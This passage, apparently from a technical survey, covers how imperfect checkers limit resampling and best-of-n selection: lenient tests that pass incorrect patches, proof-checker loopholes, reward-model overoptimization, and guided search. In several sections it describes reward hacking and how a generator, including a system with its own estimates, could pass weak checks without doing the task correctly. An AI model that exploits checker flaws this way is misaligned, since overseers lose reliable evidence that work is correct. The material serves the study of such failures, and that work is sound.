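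*SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines agent-written tests more directly, by running them on large pools of patches that the official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration wrote tests that detected the original bug and accepted the reference fix on 59% of tasks. Its tests also sorted every sampled patch correctly on only 9% of tasks. This standard is strict, because one misjudged patch fails the task, but a system that resamples can get a wrong answer through if the tests accept just one incorrect patch.

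The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues cite a set of 1,988 patches from PraPR, an earlier repair tool. All of them passed, but researchers labelled only 83 as correct. Wu and colleagues also cite experiments in which two such tools found fewer correct repairs when they searched a larger space of patches. The tools stopped at an early passing patch, and the larger space contained many more wrong patches that could pass before a correct one was found.

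Some patches pass a project's tests but are still unacceptable to its maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the issue. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

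Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen its tests about as often. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, many of them with tests that are too strict. Reviewers working with AI agents found that the main problem in 4.1% of tasks was tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete fix, while software engineers found this in 9.4%.

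In security work, a false pass can leave a system open to attack. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that AI tools can produce a patch that stops a program from crashing without removing the underlying flaw, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean has a false-accept rate close to zero. The user writes a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the rules. With f = 0, the formula gives 100% for any c above zero, and wrongful rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. Even if only one attempt in a million is a valid proof, the result is as reliable as a proof found on the first try. If a checker accepted one wrong proof in a million, about half the proofs it accepted on such a problem would be wrong, so very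 long searches are useful only with a checker as strict as Lean.

Lean can check only work that someone has written in its formal language, which rules out most everyday tasks and, in practice, some mathematics. It also confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended.

*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) includes a lemma about a checker that picks the highest-scoring of a model's first a answers and the highest-scoring of its first k, where k lies between a and 2a. By this lemma, the chance that exactly one of the two picks is correct is at most p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first pick is correct. If someone translating the lemma into Lean swapped the limits and wrote 2a ≤ k ≤ a, no positive whole numbers would meet the condition, so the statement would be true only because it applied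 to no cases. Lean would accept a short proof of it that didn't involve answers or scores.

Resampling makes a mistranslated statement more likely to survive if the generator writes the statement as well as the proof. If 2% of its translations are trivially true by accident and always pass, while the other 98% are faithful but yield a proof only once in 1,000 attempts, about 95% of the accepted proofs will be of the wrong statement. Settling on one statement before the search begins, and having a person read it, prevents this. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so reading it takes much less work than checking the argument by hand.

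### Combining checkers

Where no proof checker is available, adding a second imperfect checker and accepting only what both accept can increase the share of passes that are correct. Suppose each checker accepts 95% of correct attempts (t) and 5% of incorrect ones (f), and 2% of attempts are correct (c). If the checkers' errors are independent, the second checker raises the share from 28% to 88%, and a pass takes 49 attempts on average. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.39 on correct attempts and also on incorrect ones, matching the figure for the language-model judges described earlier, the share rises only to 47%.

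*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that combines many weak checkers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. Across the paper's 33 reward models and language-model judges, accuracy at picking a correct answer varied by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weights learned from plenty of labelled data beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but labels are expensive.

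Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the checkers agree. If checkers err independently, the rate at which two of them accept the same answer depends only on their true-accept and false-accept rates and on the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates that share from a few labelled examples. With three checkers, there are six unknown rates and six equations, three from the individual acceptance rates and three from the rates at which each pair accepts the same answer. Each further checker adds more equations than unknowns.

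Weaver uses the combined scores for best-of-n selection. With answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the level of o3-mini, a stronger model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a single small checker to imitate the ensemble, which kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%. The method's weak point is its assumption that the checkers are independent, because checkers that make the same mistakes agree with each other, and the method will then tend to overestimate their accuracy.

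### Spending more on each check

Compute can also be used to examine each attempt more closely. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 answers to each question and judge each one up to 50 times. They kept the answer with the highest average score. When the top answers nearly tied, they had the model compare them in pairs.

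On 15 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model got 1 right with a single attempt, 4 by choosing its most common answer, and 8 with this method. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the number of correct answers rose from 426 to 467. Each result comes from a single run, and 15 questions is a very small sample, but accuracy improved on all four benchmarks. The gains were largest when the number of answers and the number of checks increased together.

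On one AIME problem, only 1 of the 200 answers was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong number. The correct answer received an average score of 98% and the best-scoring wrong one 76%, so a checker that accepted anything above 70% would have let both through. With 200 answers to choose from, the searcher could set a higher threshold. This doesn't contradict the ceiling, which holds for fixed t and f, because extra attempts make a higher threshold practical and repeated checks make the scores precise enough to apply it.

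Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, work out what repeated checks cost. In their method n copies of a language model vote on each output, and the generator tries again unless at least k approve. Let G be the probability that a good output gets enough votes, B the same probability for a bad one, and r the cost of one check relative to one attempt. Then

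share of accepted outputs that are bad = (1 − c)B / (cG + (1 − c)B)

average cost = (1 + nr) / (cG + (1 − c)B)

with the cost in multiples of a single unchecked attempt. The first line is the ceiling formula again, with G and B in place of t and f. If votes are independent, a threshold between the two approval rates pushes G towards 1 and B towards 0 as n grows, so the share of bad outputs falls exponentially while the cost rises roughly in a straight line.

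They tried this on a mathematics problem where a user insists on a wrong answer, which led GPT-4o-mini to answer wrongly 62% of the time. A single checker approved 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones, which by the formulas would leave 32% of accepted answers wrong. With six votes the measured figure was 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In a second test a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret, and voting cut the rate of leaks from 22% to 3.2%. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formulas match its own predictions only with a threshold of three.)

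Watts and Sokol's extrapolation to one failure in a trillion, at 109 and 160 times the base cost, is much harder to believe. Their proof requires at least one good output to have a higher approval rate than every bad output, but they had only 62 bad outputs to examine in the first task and 11 in the second. Voting removes errors that vary from one check to the next, but not those that every copy of the checker makes. If one response in 1,000 to the mathematics problem were a wrong answer that all copies approved, at least 0.26% of accepted answers would be wrong, however many votes each one needed. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the proof's condition when the number of possible outputs is large, and they advise users to run their own tests before relying on the method.

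### Certifying where more attempts stop helping

A developer with labelled data can measure when extra attempts stop helping and cap the number of attempts there. Sarkar and Baichoo study the usual method, which is to plot best-of-n accuracy against n. In 185 sets of scored answers, the median curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by n = 10.

Choosing a budget from such a plot is risky because the point that looks best may do so only by chance. A safe choice needs error bounds that hold for every budget at once. For 100 questions and budgets up to 64, a standard method needs 192,000 answers to guarantee bounds of about three points either way with 95% confidence. Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed 79,133. It returns to every question in each round, which removes the variance due to which questions happen to be drawn. That source accounted for about three quarters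 of the variance at the largest budget.

Their theorems also show that the minimum number of answers needed for any such guarantee grows in proportion to the largest number of attempts it covers. At the same precision, certifying a curve up to a million attempts would take more than 18 million answers. That many are needed because a wrong answer that turns up only once in ten million attempts, but outscores everything else, could lower accuracy at a million attempts by more than six points.

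## What happens when the highest score among many is kept?

Many checkers return a score instead of a yes or no, and best-of-n keeps the attempt that scores highest. An accept-or-reject checker applies the same standard to every attempt, so extra attempts cannot raise its accuracy ceiling. Under best-of-n the standard rises with n, because the selected attempt must outscore more attempts. This helps as long as a higher *proxy score*, the number the checker gives, goes with a higher *true score*, the quality that number stands for. At very high proxy scores this relationship often fails, and beyond some n the selected attempts get worse while their proxy scores keep rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, or reward hacking.

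### How far the best of n moves

To see what best-of-n does to the output distribution, rank each possible answer by u, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below a rank x only if all n draws do, which has probability x^n. An answer of rank u is therefore n·u^(n−1) times as likely to come out as before, a formula that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also use. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners. For the best of n, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

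KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if two draws never tie, and otherwise it gives an upper bound. For example, a model that writes the same text every time has a divergence of zero however large n is. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average top score (standard deviations above the mean) |
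|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 |

Going from 1,000 attempts to 60,000 takes sixty times the compute, adds about 4 nats of KL divergence, and raises the top score by about one standard deviation. The top score among n attempts grows roughly as √(2 ln n), or roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

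Rejection sampling with a pass rate of one in 1,000 also takes 1,000 attempts on average, but it moves the distribution by 6.9 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. The difference arises because best-of-1,000 returns its highest-scoring draw even when none of the 1,000 is in the top 0.1%, which happens 37% of the time.

### Measuring the decline

Developers had often noticed overoptimization, but measuring it takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judges. They had this "gold" model mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote answers, a proxy selected the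 one it scored highest, and the gold model gave that answer its true score. The scale is set so that the true scores of unselected answers average zero.

For best-of-n, the true score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The true score rises to a peak of α²/4β at d = α/2β, then falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If α/2β were 2, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 attempts. Half the gain would be gone by about 310,000 attempts and all of it by about 24 million. A test that stops at a few hundred attempts could easily miss such a slow decline.

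Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it by running best-of-n with n up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had. Its constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could also predict the peak true score for different proxy sizes. Larger proxies had a lower β and therefore a higher peak, reached at a larger n. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

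Answers from a larger, 6-billion-parameter generator started out better and gained less from selection, but their true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as with the smaller generator. The gap between proxy and true scores was also nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that the checker largely determines where the peak lies.

They also ran the experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself to write answers that score highly. The best fit was then R = d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true score, and also to cause the same drop in it. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting either score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their true scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although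 reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Penalizing KL divergence during training had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

The experiment does not cover the difference between the gold model's scores and what people want, or generators that manipulate the checker on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that and warned that their laws might no longer hold once models can.

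### Noise and misjudged extremes

Part of the shortfall comes from the *winner's curse*, which Khalaf and colleagues illustrate with auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In the same way, the highest-scoring answer usually has a score that is too high by chance.

Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and the true score and the error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any rise in the proxy score is then real and half is error. The answer with the highest proxy score among 1,000 has an average proxy score of 4.6 and an average true score of 2.3. Among 60,000 answers, these averages rise to 6.0 and 3.0, so more attempts still help. Gao and colleagues show that normal errors like these can never make the true score fall, so the decline they measured must have another cause.

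They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Choosing the longest of four candidates may well be right, but choosing the longest of 10,000 produces an answer that rambles. In their account, the βd² term reflects this kind of error, which would explain why β falls as the proxy gets larger and more robust.

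### The tails of right and wrong answers

For questions with a definite answer, best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores every wrong one. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) find that the average scores of right and wrong answers matter most when there are few attempts. As attempts increase, only the upper tails matter, and the group with the wider spread eventually supplies the top score.

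If both groups have normally distributed scores, overoptimization occurs when right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation. The two top scores draw level when the number of attempts is roughly

n* = exp( (mean gap)² / (2 × (spread gap)²) )

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.25, n* is about 3,000. Doubling the spread gap to 0.5 cuts n* to about 7. A modest change in how widely the wrong answers' scores vary can therefore reduce the number of attempts over which the procedure works from thousands to a handful.

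The formula is approximate, and Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale for the turnover, not the exact best n. An example helps show how rough it is. Half of all answers are right, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With these values, we can directly calculate the chance that the highest-scoring answer is right.

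| Attempts | Winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

Accuracy peaks at about five attempts, close to the n* of 7. By 100 attempts, choosing the top-scoring answer is worse than choosing at random, because almost all the highest scores belong to wrong answers. An answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being right, but one that scores 5 has only a 12% chance.

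The same theory covers three other patterns. If right answers have both the higher mean score and the wider spread, accuracy rises steadily, and if wrong answers have both, it falls steadily. If right answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, accuracy drops at first and later recovers. Even in the favourable cases, the remaining error shrinks only as a power of n, whereas with a perfect selector it would shrink exponentially.

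Yano and colleagues tested which pattern is common by scoring the 10,000 stored answers per problem from *Large Language Monkeys* with six highly ranked reward models. The data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, a combination that leads to overoptimization. Best-of-n accuracy often rose slowly, levelled off or declined, while coverage kept growing.

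### Heavy-tailed errors

A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme errors are very rare. Some distributions have *heavy tails*, which shrink so slowly that the largest value in a sample can be far larger than the rest. Yano and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) for the argument that a reward model's errors dominate at high scores, especially if they are heavy-tailed, and that limiting the KL divergence does not solve the problem.

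Suppose true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Among 1,000 answers, the best true score is about 3, while the largest error is typically around 30, so the winner is nearly always the answer with the largest error. If errors are unrelated to quality, the winner's average true score is close to that of a random answer. As n grows, the gain from best-of-n shrinks to zero, although in this example the winner's average true score never drops below that of a random answer.

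A limit on KL divergence offers little protection, as the same example shows. Errors above 1,000 have a base probability of one in a million. Training that moved 1% of the generator's probability onto answers with such errors would produce a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. The average proxy score would rise by about 20, and the true score would stay the same.

Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n can keep improving even when the overall distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, provided that right answers dominate among the highest scores. A developer therefore needs to know which answers get the extreme scores, and a histogram of the scores alone cannot show that.

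### How many attempts the training data can support

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and this limits how much selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the limit from a simple model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true scores, and p the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

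gain in true score ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Both halves of the bound follow from how far the best of many draws can lie above the mean. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so selection can at most find the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws lies at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. The limit on K works in much the same way, because selection that uses K nats is roughly equivalent to picking the best of e^K answers.

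Their experiment tested the part about data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the peak true score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. When they added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the fit dropped to about 95%.

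The experiment clearly rules out fast growth but leaves the exact formula less certain. Plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. Under either formula, each additional comparison adds less than the one before. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Nobody has yet tested the law with human preferences.

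Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to ln(pM). For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so n should be about 2.7 times pM. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, that gives about 2,700 attempts. However, p is an idealised quantity that nobody measures, and the gain they can guarantee stops growing at a smaller K, ln(p√(2M)), which is only 11 attempts in the same example. The theory is informative about how the best achievable gain grows, but it is a poor guide to choosing n.

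Measured results suggest starting with a small n. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Performance fell once n exceeded 16. In the paper's own test with little training data, it fell once n exceeded 32. In the 185 sets of scored answers described earlier, accuracy was typically within three points of its best by n = 10. A few dozen attempts is therefore a reasonable limit for a reward model of unknown quality, and anyone who goes further should first check the results against true scores.

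### Is best-of-n the best way to choose?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can fall well short of what the same reward model makes possible. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, and let C measure how much more often an ideal generator would give the good answers than the base model does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average true score of best-of-n falls short of the ideal generator's by up to

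C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows because selecting from n draws can make a misjudged answer up to n times as common. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is 0.1. The best possible method would have a shortfall of about √(Cε²), or 0.03. In the worst case, no choice of n achieves this, because raising n to get more candidates also makes selection favor the reward model's errors more strongly.

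Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, draws a batch of answers and uses the scores to set a threshold. It then accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A very high score makes an answer more likely to be returned, but only up to a limit set separately. Past a certain point, more draws make the result more precise without increasing the pressure on the reward model.

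Huang and colleagues compared the methods using 8,192 attempts per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single attempt, for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, on school mathematics.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
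| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strong ones. Many of the differences across all the experiments were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned its setting but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a conclusion more favorable to best-of-n than the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. They measure success by the *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one in a direct comparison, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do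 much worse. They also point out that tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic method in the earlier paper's experiments.

The two results are compatible because their measures treat rare answers differently. The worst cases for average true score depend on a small set of answers with very high or very low value. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally, as a single loss each. The win rate suits a chat assistant, where developers already collect preferences in pairs. For a safety check, where one disaster can outweigh thousands of slightly better answers, the average is more relevant, and the criticism of best-of-n still applies. If answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

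Both also find that drawing too many answers does harm. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing many answers and picking one at random from a fixed top fraction. If that fraction is 1%, 10,000 draws leave the best 100 to choose from. Extra draws locate the top 1% more accurately but don't push the choice toward more extreme scores. Sriraman and Block prove that the performance guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows, but they ran no experiments.

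### Other remedies

The most direct remedy is to use some true scores to choose n. *HedgeTune*, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer. The method ranks the sample by proxy score, then uses the n·u^(n−1) weights to calculate the average true score for any n without repeating the selection.

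Suppose an answer's true score equals its rank u in the reward model's ranking up to the 95th percentile and is zero above that. The average true score for best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1), which rises from 0.45 with one attempt to 0.62 with four, then falls to 0.07 with 50. A reward model that is perfect on 95% of answers can be dangerous to use with more than a few attempts.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the average true score has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. This holds only if the true score also has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. If the only good answers were between the 80th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and in the top 0.01%, the average would rise, fall and then rise again, and a search could stop at the wrong n.

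They also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks among the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them. In one test, they drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more attempts, tuned soft best-of-n had a true score about 10% higher than plain best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on comparisons with 25% label noise, and tuning again avoided the decline. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was one that ignored it.

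*Regularized selection* chooses an answer without using true scores. Jinnai and colleagues add a bonus to each answer's proxy score for its average similarity to the other answers in the batch, so an unusual answer with an extremely high proxy score is less likely to be chosen. Their proxies were weak, with rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the reference model that supplied the true scores. With up to 128 answers per prompt, the method beat plain best-of-n in a wide range of settings. A penalty based on how improbable each answer was, which is closer to a limit on KL divergence, didn't help in most cases. The similarity bonus is a drawback on hard problems, because when only one answer in 200 is right, as on the AIME question described earlier, it favours the common wrong answer.

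Yano and colleagues use their theory for early stopping. As the scores for a question come in, a program fits two normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers. If the other distribution is wider, the program calculates n* and stops once the number of attempts reaches it, but never before 32. They tested the rule on the reward model with the most frequent overoptimization. It was more accurate than plain best-of-n and used far fewer attempts on problems where extra attempts did harm, but it did not improve accuracy where they helped. The rule requires no labels, but it depends on right answers having the higher average score, so it is least reliable where the reward model is worst.

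A developer can also combine several scoring models. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) extend HedgeTune by using a small set of true scores to learn a weight for each model, which can be negative if the model tends to give worse answers higher scores. They report that this made selection more robust on science questions with images and on school mathematics. The benefit depends on how different the models' errors are. In a simplified case, they derive the same discount for correlated models as the one given earlier for correlated attempts, so at a correlation of 0.39 even an unlimited number of equally good models would count as fewer than three independent ones.

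## Does search guided by the checker make passing cheaper?

Rejection sampling throws away a whole attempt even if only one part of it is wrong. If the checker can evaluate unfinished work, the generator can keep the good part and redraw only the rest, which can reduce the work needed to pass from millions of attempts to the equivalent of a few. The reduction depends on how well the checker evaluates unfinished work, and if it does this badly, guided search can be worse than plain resampling.

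### Twenty steps at even odds

Suppose an output has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. Only one attempt in 2^20 gets all 20 right, so resampling whole outputs takes about a million attempts on average, or 21 million steps. If a perfect checker tests each step as soon as it is written, the generator can redraw that step until it passes. This takes an average of two draws per step, or 40 for the whole output. For D steps that are each right with probability q, the average number of step draws is D/q^D when the checker tests only finished outputs and D/q when it tests every step.

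Even occasional checks save a lot, as the table shows for the same 20 steps.

| Checker runs after every | Average step draws | Average checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 20,971,520 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 steps | 20,480 | 2,048 |
| 5 steps | 640 | 128 |
| 2 steps | 80 | 40 |
| 1 step | 40 | 40 |

Adding a single check at the halfway point reduces the computation the search needs by a factor of about 1,000. The earlier rule that choosing among n finished draws can make an output at most n times as likely still applies. But redrawing a step until it passes makes the right step twice as likely, and over 20 steps these factors multiply to about a million. The accepted outputs are as far from the base distribution as with rejection sampling, at 13.9 nats, but the computation needed no longer grows exponentially with that distance.

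The saving is much smaller when passing is already common. If half of all whole outputs pass, resampling takes 40 step draws and 2 checks on average, while checking every step takes about 21 of each. Guided search then saves compute only if checks need little of it, and the amount they need varies widely. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the compute needed to check 32 solutions to a competition mathematics problem. A small scoring model added 2% to the compute used to generate the solutions, while a checker that wrote out its reasoning used over 50% more compute than generating them did.

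Scores that take little compute can also save time by ending a search early. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, ran many solutions in parallel, scored the answers each one reached along the way, and stopped when a score was high enough. Their method matched the best accuracy of other scoring methods in less than half the time.

### What a step checker has to know

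The calculation assumes that the checker can judge each step as it appears, and that any sequence of accepted steps can still lead to an acceptable output. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, build both assumptions into their definition of a perfect step checker, which accepts the beginning of an output exactly when some continuation would pass. They prove the general version of the 20-step result, which is that if only one string of D random bits is acceptable, rejection sampling needs D × 2^D calls to the generator on average, and step-by-step checking needs 2D.

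They also show how much information such a checker may need. In one example, the output must be a string of bits with an even number of ones. The generator picks every bit but the last at random, then adds a last bit that makes the number of ones odd unless the earlier bits match a secret string. No unfinished string looks better than any other, and any method without a step checker needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average for a string of D bits, or about 524,000 for 20 bits. A step checker could help only if it had access to the secret string.

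Another example is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Anyone can check a proposed set by adding it up, but finding one is NP-hard. A fast, perfect step checker would make finding one easy, so such a checker almost certainly doesn't exist.

Real step checkers are therefore approximations. Some predict whether the steps so far are correct, although a proof can have ten valid steps and still be no closer to its conclusion. Others estimate the chance that the output will eventually succeed.

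Checking each step can also change the mix of passing outputs. Suppose a model starts with approach A or approach B equally often. Half of the A attempts pass, but only 1% of the B attempts do. Under rejection sampling, 98% of accepted outputs use approach A. A step checker that rejects only dead ends accepts both openings, so half the accepted outputs use approach B. Botta and colleagues prove that this kind of distortion can occur even with a perfect step checker. Resampling whole outputs doesn't change the share of passing outputs that have a hidden security hole, but guided search can raise it if the hole is more common in approaches that rarely pass.

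### Backtracking and beam search

The simplest form of guided search, *tokenwise rejection sampling*, redraws each token until the step checker accepts the text so far. The search can get stuck if the mistake is in an earlier token. Botta and colleagues therefore let the program backtrack. When the checker predicts an error, the program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely choices, and resumes random sampling from the model. It can backtrack only a fixed number of times.

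They first tested this on a small model that completes strings of nested brackets. Their checker was a single linear layer trained on about 800 examples. Starting from points just before its earlier mistakes, the model completed 33% of strings correctly without the checker and 92% with up to four backtracks of six tokens each. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, up to four backtracks of four tokens cut errors from 240 to 179.

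In a more realistic test, the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama wrote test cases for a simple Python function. Backtracking raised the share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%, and it found more of them per call to the model. Replacing the trained checker with a rule that was always right raised the share only to 71.9%, so Botta and colleagues suspect that the generator had become the main limit. Most attempts on this task were already good, so backtracking could not reduce the work nearly as much as in the 20-step example.

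*Beam search* extends several partial outputs at once. In the step-level version, the generator writes K candidates for the first step, the checker scores them, and the program keeps the best b. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each survivor, and the checker scores all K extended outputs. This repeats until b outputs are finished. With K = 64 and b = 8, the program keeps 8 of 64 candidates at every step. Beam search needs only a ranking, so it works with a checker that returns scores without a clear threshold. But it never returns to discarded candidates, so a single bad ranking can remove every path to a correct answer.

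### When small errors add up

Suppose a step checker accepts every right step and 5% of wrong ones, and the generator again gets each step right half the time. About 95% of accepted steps are then right, but all 20 steps are right in only 38% of outputs. If a reliable final check catches the failures and the generator starts over after each one, a correct output takes about 100 step draws on average, still far fewer than 21 million. With 100 steps, fewer than 1% of outputs have no wrong steps, and the average rises to about 25,000 draws.

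Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call this error amplification and study how to prevent it. In one of their examples, the checker's score always reflects the previous step instead of the current one. This score doesn't help a sampler that only moves forward, because every candidate for the next step gets the same score, but a sampler that can go back could use it to undo a bad step.

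Their algorithm, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on a tree of unfinished outputs. At each move, it may add a step or erase the last one. The chance of adding a particular step depends on how likely the generator is to write it and on the checker's estimate for the extended output. The chance of going back depends on the estimate for the current output. (The full version also stays put half the time, for mathematical reasons.)

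Rohatgi and colleagues prove that small errors then stop adding up if the final check is exact and every intermediate estimate is within a constant factor of the true value. Finished outputs follow the intended distribution as closely as desired, and the number of moves grows roughly as the cube of the output's length, or as the square with a refinement. If estimates are off by a factor of two, the bound on the length of each walk is 16 times as large, but it grows with the number of steps in the same way.

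This result matters for oversight because even if the final checker judges only finished work, a system could have its own rough estimates of which beginnings lead to a pass. With those estimates, it could, in theory, pass a strict yes-or-no check without the exponentially many attempts that blind resampling needs. It would still have to get the estimates from somewhere, and learning them from past verdicts is difficult when almost nothing has passed.

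The accuracy condition is also strict. If the errors are small only on average across good outputs, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, and the number of moves grows as the fifth power of the length. If the errors are small only on average across the generator's ordinary outputs, no efficient method can guarantee a useful result. A checker trained on ordinary outputs may therefore be accurate in testing but still guide the search poorly toward rare successes.

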